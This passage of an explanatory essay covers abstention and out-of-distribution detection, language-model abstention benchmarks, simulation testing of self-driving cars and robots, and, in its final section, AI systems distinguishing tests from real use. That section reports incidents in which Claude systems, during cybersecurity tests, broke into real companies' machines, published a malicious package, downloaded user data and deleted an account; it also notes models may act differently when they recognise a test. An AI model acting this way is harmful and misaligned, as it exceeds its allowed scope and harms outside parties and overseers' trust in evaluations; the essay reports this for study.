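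For a missile warning, a penalty of 0.1 for declining to answer is arguably far too high, because a false launch is much worse than ten telephone calls. If the penalty were one millionth of that for a wrong answer, the system would need a probability above 99.9999 percent, and 99.9 percent would fail. Even so, a program that has no entry for the moon could calculate 99.99999 percent and pass.

Chow's rule depends on correct probabilities. Dalitz points out in *kNN Confidence and Rejection* that Chow assumed the designers know all the classes and probabilities beforehand. The rule therefore covers doubt between a missile and an aircraft, but not an object from a class the designers didn't anticipate, because that class has no probability that could lower the others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes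 a separate threshold for each class. Designers could then require more certainty for "missile" than for "meteor", though they would still have to guess how wrong the probabilities might be.

### Coverage and risk

A system that may abstain has two measures of performance. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Suppose a hospital's system reads 1,000 X-rays and its confidence is accurate:

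| Confidence | X-rays | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 6 |
| 95% | 300 | 15 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 |

If the system answers all 1,000 X-rays, it makes 61 errors, a risk of 6.1 percent. If it leaves the 100 least certain X-rays to a radiologist, coverage falls to 90 percent and risk to 2.3 percent. If it answers only the 600 most certain, coverage is 60 percent and risk is 1 percent. If each abstention counts as a tenth of an error, the totals are 61, 31 and 46, so the hospital does best at 90 percent coverage, which is also the result under Chow's rule.

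A hospital that cannot decide how bad abstaining is compared with a wrong answer can set a maximum risk and have the system answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best strategy for doing this when the distribution is known. None of these figures would hold for patients with a new disease, because the hospital measured the system's confidence on patients without it.

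### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee even if the system's probabilities are wrong. The system outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer at least as often as the user requires. A common version has four steps:

1. Developers set aside some cases that played no part in training, say nine radar echoes with known causes.
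2. For each echo, they calculate a strangeness score, which is one minus the probability that the system gave to the right answer. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.80.
3. They choose how often the set should contain the right answer, say 80 percent of the time. The nine echoes and the next one make ten, and 80 percent of ten is eight, so they take the eighth score, 0.65, as the limit.
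4. For a new echo, the set includes every label with a strangeness score of at most 0.65, meaning a probability of at least 0.35.

If a new echo gets probabilities of 0.50 for "missile", 0.40 for "aircraft" and 0.10 for "meteor", the set contains both "missile" and "aircraft". The system can then abstain because more than one answer remains.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new echo is no different in kind from the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any rank from first to tenth. It therefore has an 80 percent chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the set contains the right answer.

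This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the ten echoes was equally likely. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption. For example, balls drawn from a bag without replacement are exchangeable, although each draw changes what is left. If nine echoes come from ordinary nights and the tenth from the first moonrise, the orders are not equally likely and the guarantee no longer applies. With a probability of 0.91 for "missile" and 0.045 for each of the others, the set for the moon's echo would contain only "missile", so the system would not abstain.

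The guarantee also holds only on average. A system could include the right answer for every common kind of echo, omit it for every rare kind, and still reach 80 percent.

### Confidence far from the data

Out-of-distribution detectors try to score how unfamiliar each input is. The simplest method uses the classifier's top probability and treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, report that this method still competes with more elaborate ones, but they object that it measures something other than unfamiliarity. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs gives a low top probability to a blurred photograph that could show either, although both animals are familiar. It may give a high one to a picture of an airplane that happens to contain the features it uses to tell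 cats from dogs.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can even increase as inputs move further from the training data. Many neural networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative number and leave a positive number unchanged. Each score that such a network computes is therefore a function made of linear pieces joined together. Multiplying all the numbers in an input by a larger and larger factor eventually keeps the input on one piece, where the gaps between the scores, and so the network's confidence, almost always keep growing.

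With two labels, a gap of g between their scores gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 1 / [1 + exp(−g)]. A gap of 1 gives 73 percent, a gap of 5 gives 99.3 percent, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent. As the gap grows, the probability approaches 100 percent however little the input resembles the training data, so a threshold like Chow's cannot reject an unfamiliar input with a large enough gap.

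The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because a pixel's brightness has a maximum. It also doesn't apply to networks that base their scores on the distance to stored examples. Hein and colleagues proved that these networks give all labels nearly equal probability far from the data. They also reduced overconfidence in ReLU networks by training them to give low confidence on images of random noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra label that becomes the most probable one far from the training data. These methods would not flag the moon's echoes if they appeared at ordinary missile distances.

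### Distance and density

A second kind of detector uses the network's features, the list of numbers it calculates just before the final scores. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee et al. (2018) calculated the average features for each label and how much the features vary around those averages. They measured how far a new image was from the nearest average, relative to that variation. For example, if one feature averages 10 for dogs with a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 16 has a distance of [(16 − 10) / 2]² = 9. With many features, the calculation also accounts for correlations between them.

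They trained a network on the ten kinds of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 and tested detection on photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, using the top probability caught 32 percent of the house numbers, and using the basic distance caught 55 percent. The full method, which combined several layers and slightly altered each image, caught 96 percent.

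Li and colleagues show how feature distance can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then measured how well feature distance distinguished those images from pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training didn't require the network to learn what makes a dog different from a cat, so the two had similar features.

They also tested larger networks trained on ImageNet. To find out whether the features contained enough information to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, they trained a second program on both kinds, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even this program could not reliably separate the two on the hardest images. Using only the most informative features raised the distance method's AUC by more than 10 points on average, but the features that worked best for one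 collection of images made detection worse on others.

A third approach is to estimate how common each kind of input is. A generative system learns from unlabelled images to assign every possible image a density, which should be high for images like those in its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained one on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the house numbers. They measured density in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 colour values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, and the density of a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image.

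The reverse did not happen when they trained the system on house numbers. They trace the effect partly to the house-number images being more uniform. A biased coin shows how a highly probable outcome can still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin.

### What theory allows

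These failures could be faults of particular methods, but some limits apply to every method. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends their 2022 paper on when a detector trained only on familiar inputs can approach the best possible performance as its training data grow. They proved that no method does so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. If the two distributions overlap, as when the moon and a missile give the same reading, training on familiar inputs cannot show how often each source occurs.

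Detection can remain impossible even if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. A finite set of training images leaves gaps, and an image in a gap might be of a familiar kind that has not come up yet or of an unfamiliar kind. Fang and colleagues proved that, for ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but it is so large that we can infer little from this result about training sets of realistic size. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

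Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is farther than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of some training case and rejects it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because all of those are too far away, and it rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, developers can calculate in advance how many training cases they need.

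### A guarantee with a price

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that keeps errors low under any change in the mix of inputs, even one chosen by an opponent. The method needs the new inputs but not their correct answers.

Suppose a street has 100 houses, and the answer is "yes" up to some house and "no" after it. The training data cover houses 1 to 60, all with the answer "yes". A system might learn to answer "yes" for every house, but a rule that switches to "no" after house 60 fits the data equally well. The two rules disagree about houses 61 to 100, so the system abstains when asked about those houses.

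In general, the method looks for a rule that agrees with the learned rule on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then searches again until no such rule is left. The true rule is one of the candidates, so if the learned rule still made many mistakes on the accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there and the search would continue.

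This approach has several limitations. The system may have to wait for a batch of new inputs before it can decide which ones to answer. The guarantee requires the right answer for each input to stay the same, so it does not cover concept shift. It also assumes that one of the candidate rules is correct. If even the best rule makes some errors, the guarantee becomes much weaker.

No fixed limit applies to how often the system abstains in use. Goldwasser and colleagues give the bound

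abstention in use ≤ abstention on the training distribution + V

where V is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of inputs. If every house on the street is equally likely in use, V is 40 percent, and the system does abstain on 40 percent of houses. If the new inputs have no overlap with the old ones, V is 100 percent and the system may abstain on everything.

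Learning also takes more data under arbitrary shift. With n training cases and a set of rules of complexity d, the error without shift falls roughly in proportion to d/n. Under arbitrary shift, the combined rate of errors in use and unnecessary abstentions falls only as √(d/n), and the paper proves that this slower rate is unavoidable. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants, d/n is 0.01 percent and √(d/n) is 1 percent.

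Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstentions can unfairly affect one group. If developers trained a face classifier mostly on light-skinned people, it might keep declining to classify dark-skinned people. Collecting better data would be preferable to abstaining in that case.

### Language systems that should decline

A language system can abstain by writing that it does not know or by asking for missing information. If a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, the system should ask what the dog weighs. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 language systems on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had false premises or no known answer. The researchers made others by deleting the facts needed to solve a maths or science problem.

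Language models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less, on average, than the models they came from. They often filled in the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer even though their reasoning contained doubts. Another language model labeled whether each response was an abstention, and in a check its labels matched human judgments 88 percent of the time.

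*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also compares reasoning models with their ordinary versions and attributes the reasoning models' worse abstention to their reasoning training. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention, but the paper tested this only on models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are better at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no improvement from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 405 billion. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tended to abstain better. The two studies used different models, so neither result settles whether size helps in general.

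Training a system to abstain more often is easier than training it to abstain on the right questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested language systems on 1,000 questions, some answerable and some not, along with retrieved documents. Special training raised one small system's rate of correct abstention from 35.7 to 89.3 percent. But the trained system attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions, and the share it got right fell from 49.1 to 22.7 percent.

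Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only slightly, from 50.3 to 52.2 percent. It should have risen sharply if the system had mainly declined questions it would have got wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the system, because training taught it to rely only on the documents, while the test also accepted answers from its own knowledge.

### How scoring rewards guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that common tests encourage systems to guess. When they asked three systems what "PGGB" stands for, each invented a different answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Only one of ten influential tests they examined gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

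If a wrong answer instead costs L points, answering with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average, while abstaining earns zero. Answering is worthwhile only when

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer gives a confidence threshold of 50 percent, and a penalty of 9 gives 90 percent, the same threshold as Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.1 for declining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question so that the system can adjust to it.

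They tried a simple safeguard on four systems from 2025 using 4,326 factual questions. Each system answered twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. Without any statement of the scoring in the questions, the average scores changed as follows:

| System | No penalty for errors | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
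| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every system, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved scores under every penalty. Without it, all four systems scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

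This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence that such scores caused the guessing, because the experiment did not train any system under different scoring. The safeguard relies on invented answers varying from one attempt to the next, so a system that repeats the same mistake will pass the check.

### Noticing without recognising

Adding a detector moves part of Smith's problem into the detector, which needs its own model of what counts as unfamiliar, and that model can be incomplete too. In the dog experiment, the detector relied on features that omitted the difference between dogs and cats. Garov and Chaudhuri's guarantee likewise requires someone to choose how to measure distance and to know the minimum gap.

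But noticing that something is strange can take much less knowledge than identifying it. Radar engineers could accept only echoes that return within a second of the delays they expect from missiles. The moon's echo takes longer than that, so this rule would reject it even if no one had thought of the moon. Changing the radar's frequency worked in a similar way. The engineers would need to know that delay was worth checking, and the rule would still accept an unknown object close to the radar.

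People can also notice a fault without knowing its cause. On June 3, 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed missiles heading for the United States because a faulty chip was filling in the number of missiles with random digits. Borning reports that the officers on duty doubted the attack before anyone knew about the chip, because NORAD had no sign of missiles, the numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different information. Knowing that a real attack would look more consistent was enough for the officers to doubt this one.

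The objection therefore rules out a universal detector, as Fang and colleagues' theorems do, but detectors can still be useful. A detector is most valuable when it checks something the main system does not use, such as the delay of an echo or a report from a separate sensor, and adds little when it depends on the same features as the main system.

### Who receives the case

Abstention helps only if somebody can take over in time. Suppose a system screens 100,000 messages a day and abstains on 5 percent of them. If a person needs two minutes to review each one, the work takes 21 people working eight-hour days. If a new kind of message triples the abstentions, it takes 63 people.

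*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies systems with a limit on how often they may abstain, which is useful when people can handle only so many of the cases passed to them. But the limit also forces these systems to answer more unfamiliar cases when many arrive at once.

In 1980 the officers took three minutes and 12 seconds to cancel the alert. By then the Strategic Air Command had ordered about 100 bomber crews to start their engines. During the 1979 false alarm, which lasted six minutes, ten fighter aircraft took off. Borning thought the United States was nowhere near launching its missiles on either occasion, mainly because the procedures relied on human judgement and left enough time for it. He expected officers to be much less willing to dismiss a warning during a crisis.

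He also worried that computers were combining more and more data while people had less time to check the results. With a Pershing II missile 12 minutes away, a Soviet system that abstained after five minutes would have left people seven minutes to examine the evidence and decide. If they could not decide in time, their missiles would stay in the silos, the outcome supporters of launch-on-warning wanted to avoid.

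## Testing in simulation and the gap to the real world

Nobody could have tested an automatic launch system against a real attack, so its designers would have had to rely on simulated attacks. In 1985 Smith and Thompson each argued, for slightly different reasons, that simulation could not replace a test against a real one.

Smith objected that a simulation also rests on a model and does not check that model against the world. Thompson made the stronger claim that a simulation "necessarily recapitulates the specification" of the system under test. If the Thule designers had built a simulator from their own list of things that return radar echoes, the simulator would have left out the moon, and the warning program would have passed the test.

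Smith's claim is true of every simulation, but Thompson's holds only if the simulator and the system leave out the same things. If the simulator had instead been built by the engineers at Millstone Hill, who had bounced a message off the moon in 1959, they might well have included the moon, and the warning program would then have raised a false alarm in the test. The test would still have compared the program with a model, but one that left out different things.

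Separate teams' mistakes are not fully independent, however. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program, which read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They ran all 27 programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than chance would explain, and on two inputs eight programs failed. These were programming errors, not omissions from a model of the world, but they suggest that people working separately find the same things difficult.

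Engineers can also compare a simulator directly with the real world. American regulators require advanced flight simulators to match recordings from real flights within set limits. But those recordings came mostly from normal flying, and a simulator could behave quite unlike the aircraft in a full stall, when the wings lose much of their lift. In 2016 the regulators added requirements for simulating full stalls. Thompson's objection is therefore weak for normal flight, where engineers have plenty of recordings, and stronger for conditions nobody has recorded.

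The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the physical world. Self-driving cars are a good way to study it because their developers use simulation heavily and now also have a lot of evidence from the road.

### How many miles a road test needs

Simulation is attractive partly because serious accidents are so rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a self-driving car would have to go to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance of getting through one mile without a death was therefore

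R = 1 − 0.0000000109 = 0.9999999891

A car exactly as dangerous as the average driver would get through n miles without a death with probability Rⁿ. To have 95 percent confidence that the car is no worse, that probability has to be at most 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

In the best case, where nobody dies, a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 578 million.

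Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. *Driving to Safety* concludes that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before they release a car.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates, including RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement, rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the simpler formula above. It also matters little at 5 billion miles, because a car 20 percent safer than human drivers would still be involved in about 44 deaths over that distance, but it matters more for much safer cars.

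In a simulator, developers can repeat a near-collision thousands of times without hurting anyone. They can also give two versions of the software exactly the same situation, which they cannot do on a road.

### What driverless fleets have shown

In the summer of 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reached roughly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March, and it reports more than 270 million by the end of June. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July.

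This does not complete the test that Kalra and Paddock described, because people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The calculation does not account for fault, so this crash counts. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for cars that drive mostly on city streets.

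Injuries are more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes up to March 2026 with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 50 crashes with a serious injury or death. They were in about three.

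The company chose the method, and some of its choices affect the result. For example, it raised the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 percent instead of 82 percent, which is still large. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes that researchers judged serious enough for a police report, or about 1.3 per million miles. The evidence that these cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do is therefore very good.

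Most of this evidence came from carrying passengers, after the company had decided that the cars were safe enough to release. Smith thought people should rely on this kind of record from real use. But the record covers many versions of the software, and the figures for human drivers leave out freeways, so it provides little evidence about how the cars handle freeways. Before releasing new software or extending service to a new kind of road, developers still have to rely on simulation and limited road tests.

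### Checking a simulator against the road

Developers can test new driving software realistically by replaying a recorded drive to it. This works well for checking what the software detects, because the sensor data are real. It works less well for checking decisions, because the recorded road users cannot react to them. If the new software brakes two seconds earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind will drive into it. Developers therefore replace the other road users with simulated ones that react, and then they need evidence that the simulated ones behave like people.

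Records of real crashes make a useful test because the car's designers did not choose them. In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with their simulated car. It avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other one. But these crashes all involved human drivers, so they cannot include mistakes that only a self-driving car would make.

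Developers can also run the same scenario in the simulator and on a test track. Daniel Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with a self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy. Of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3 percent were safe on the track. In this experiment, which had few runs, the simulator was useful for choosing which scenarios to test on the track but was a poor substitute for those tests.

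A third use of simulators is to search for failures. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in a million miles, and the software crashes in a tenth of those cases. That is one crash in 10 million miles, so ordinary simulation would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. If developers make the dangerous manoeuvre 10,000 times as common, they will see a crash about every 1,000 miles. They then count each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash, which gives the right rate:

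(1 / 1,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 10,000,000

This method is another use of importance weighting. Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in 2023 that a learned version of it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The result is only as accurate as the figure of one dangerous manoeuvre in a million miles, which has to come from real-road data. The search also cannot find situations that the simulator cannot produce.

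Regulators now ask for evidence about the simulator itself. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, lets manufacturers use simulation if they show which scenarios it is valid for and how well its results agree with physical tests. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require an assessment of five properties:

- capability: what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
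- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive

The accuracy requirement partly answers Smith, because someone now has to compare the model with the world, but only for scenarios that are also tested physically. The European rules also require manufacturers to report safety problems after the vehicles are in use, which is the only way to learn about scenarios nobody thought to test.

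### Varying the simulator

Robot developers often train a system in simulation as well as test it there, because a simulated robot can practise for years without wearing out. But the system may learn to depend on details of the simulator, such as the exact friction of a surface.

A common remedy is domain randomisation, which means training the system in many versions of the simulator with randomly chosen properties. The system has to find behaviour that works across all of them, and the developers hope that the real world will be like one more version. If ξ stands for the properties of one version, and P for the distribution from which developers draw them, training looks for the behaviour π with the highest average reward:

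maximise E[reward(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from P

OpenAI used this method in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) to train a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. In each simulated attempt, the developers varied the block's weight from 50 to 150 percent of the normal value, the friction from 70 to 130 percent, and many other properties. They then counted how many times in a row the real hand could turn the block to a requested position, up to a maximum of 50. The averages over ten trials were:

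| Training in simulation | Successes in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All variations | 18.8 |
| Without variations in physical properties such as friction | 3.5 |
| Without allowances for unmodelled effects | 3.5 |
| No variations | 1.1 |

Randomisation made a very large difference, but it did not close the gap between simulation and the real hand. The fully trained system averaged 43.4 successes per trial in simulation, while its trials on the real hand ranged from 1 to 50 successes. Training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with about three years without it.

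The method assumes that the real world lies within the range of the variations. If the real friction were half the normal value, the system would never have trained on anything like it. The method also assumes that the developers vary the right properties. A simulator for the Thule radar could have randomly varied the speed, number and strength of missile echoes without ever producing an echo from the moon.

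The allowances for unmodelled effects are a partial exception. They included delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes on the block, which stood in for forces the developers could not describe. A system that copes with random pushes may also cope with a force nobody thought of, if that force is small and acts similarly.

### Simulators learned from data

Developers increasingly train the simulator too. A learned simulator is a network that uses the recent past and the system's next action to predict what the sensors will record next. If its training data contain enough examples, it can reproduce things that nobody wrote a rule for, such as how pedestrians hesitate at a kerb. Randomly sampled data have the same advantage over a written list.

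But a learned simulator can itself fail under distribution shift. If its training data come from careful drivers, they contain few cases of a car drifting into oncoming traffic, so the simulator has little basis for predicting what happens next. The test will rely on such predictions when the software being tested drives worst. And if developers train the driving software and the simulator on the same recordings, both may lack data on the same situations, so Thompson's objection applies again.

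Small errors also accumulate, because the simulator makes each prediction from its previous ones. Suppose it takes ten steps a second, and each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing something impossible, such as a car that vanishes. The chance of at least one such error is about 8 percent in eight seconds and 45 percent in a minute.

A system that trains inside a learned simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a simulator on recordings of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, then trained a player entirely inside the simulator. When the simulator's predictions had little randomness, the player survived for 2,086 time steps on average in the simulator but only 193 in the actual game, slightly less than a player that moved at random. It had learned to rely on the simulated monsters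 hardly ever firing. More randomness in the predictions made the simulated game harder, and a player trained in it survived for an average of only 918 steps there but 1,092 in the actual game.

In February 2026 Waymo announced a learned simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive video. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge range of videos, the simulator can produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. This addresses the problem of shared recordings better than earlier methods did. But the simulated sensor readings are harder to check, since there may be no real readings of an elephant to compare them with. A safety proof that used such a simulator as its model of the world would have the same weakness.

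### A towed pickup and closed freeway lanes

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle across two lanes when a driverless Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the two vehicles stayed pointed in different directions. Presumably the software predicted that the pickup would move roughly the way it faced.

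The second collision is more instructive because both cars ran the same software. Two human drivers would probably not have made the same unusual mistake within minutes of each other. When thousands of cars share the same software, an omission that rarely matters can cause several accidents when the situation does come up. The shared software also let Waymo correct the mistake quickly. It began installing a fix nine days later and had updated every car by January 12.

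Closed freeway lanes have been harder to deal with. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Waymo had stopped freeway trips in May, and it resumed them later in the year. On November 5 three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's motor vehicle department then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

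Waymo stopped freeway trips in every city and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none involving a collision or injury. The company has no permanent remedy yet.

By November, Waymo knew about closed lanes and had already tried to correct the problem, so they were more like the birds on the DEW Line than the moon at Thule. Any tests Waymo ran before it reopened the freeways did not show that the correction was inadequate. Taking the cars off freeways is a more dependable remedy because it does not require a better description of construction zones. In Jackson's terms, the assumptions in W no longer have to be true of freeways.

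There is similar doubt about Waymo's 2025 software correction for cars that drove past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that American regulators began investigating the correction in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it. The correction may still have helped, since the fleet was also driving many more miles by then.

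### A simulated humanoid and a real production line

Two robot results from November 2026 show that scores from a simulator and from a factory should be read differently. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well language systems could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In the announcement of *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind reported that a real humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success.

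The simulated result is good evidence that a general-purpose language system can work out how to control a humanoid body, and it allows a fair comparison between systems because all of them can attempt the same tasks in the same simulator. The measured success rate is imprecise even for the simulator. With 100 independent attempts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, and repeated attempts at the same ten tasks may not be independent. The result doesn't measure the success rate of a physical robot, whose motors may overheat and whose hands may slip. A language system might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

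The factory result has no sim-to-real gap, because the parts, the robot and the production lines were real. Mercedes-Benz could use it to estimate how often someone would have to step in if the robot kept doing the same job, which at 96 percent is about once in 25 attempts. But a production line is much more regular than most places, and the same robot might do much worse in a kitchen, or on the same line after a supplier changes the packaging.

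The two scores also don't show that physical work is easier than simulated work, because the robots, tasks and software were all different. To measure the gap, someone would have to run the same system on the same tasks in both settings, as OpenAI did with its robot hand.

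## When an AI system can tell a test from real use

Comparing a system on the same tasks in two settings is fair only if the system does not act on the difference between the settings. Language systems often write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, so they can act on that difference. They sometimes mistake real use for a test, and people have made the opposite mistake of taking a test for real use.

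### A training tape on the live screens

On November 9, 1979, a technician at NORAD loaded a tape of simulated attack data into a computer. The data reached the live warning system, and officers at the main American warning centres saw what looked like a Soviet missile attack. Borning writes that someone had connected the computer to the live system by mistake. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, calls the routing inexplicable and reports that the Pentagon's investigator could never reproduce it.

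The senior duty officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. They could not tell from the tape that the attack was simulated, because the tape was designed to imitate a real one. But NORAD's procedures called for confirmation from a separate system, such as the radars that track missiles in flight, and those radars had nothing to detect. The alert ended after six minutes. Neither Borning nor Wright reports that anyone explained away evidence against an attack.

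### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude systems entered real companies' computers during cybersecurity tests. Its fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September. In each test, the system had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions did not list which machines belonged to the exercise. They stated that the system had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

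| System | What it wrote about its real targets | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Unreleased research system | Other contestants' machines in a replica of the internet | Broke into an outside company's systems | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
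| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real site that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Took over an outside machine and read one person's data | It used up its allowance of text |

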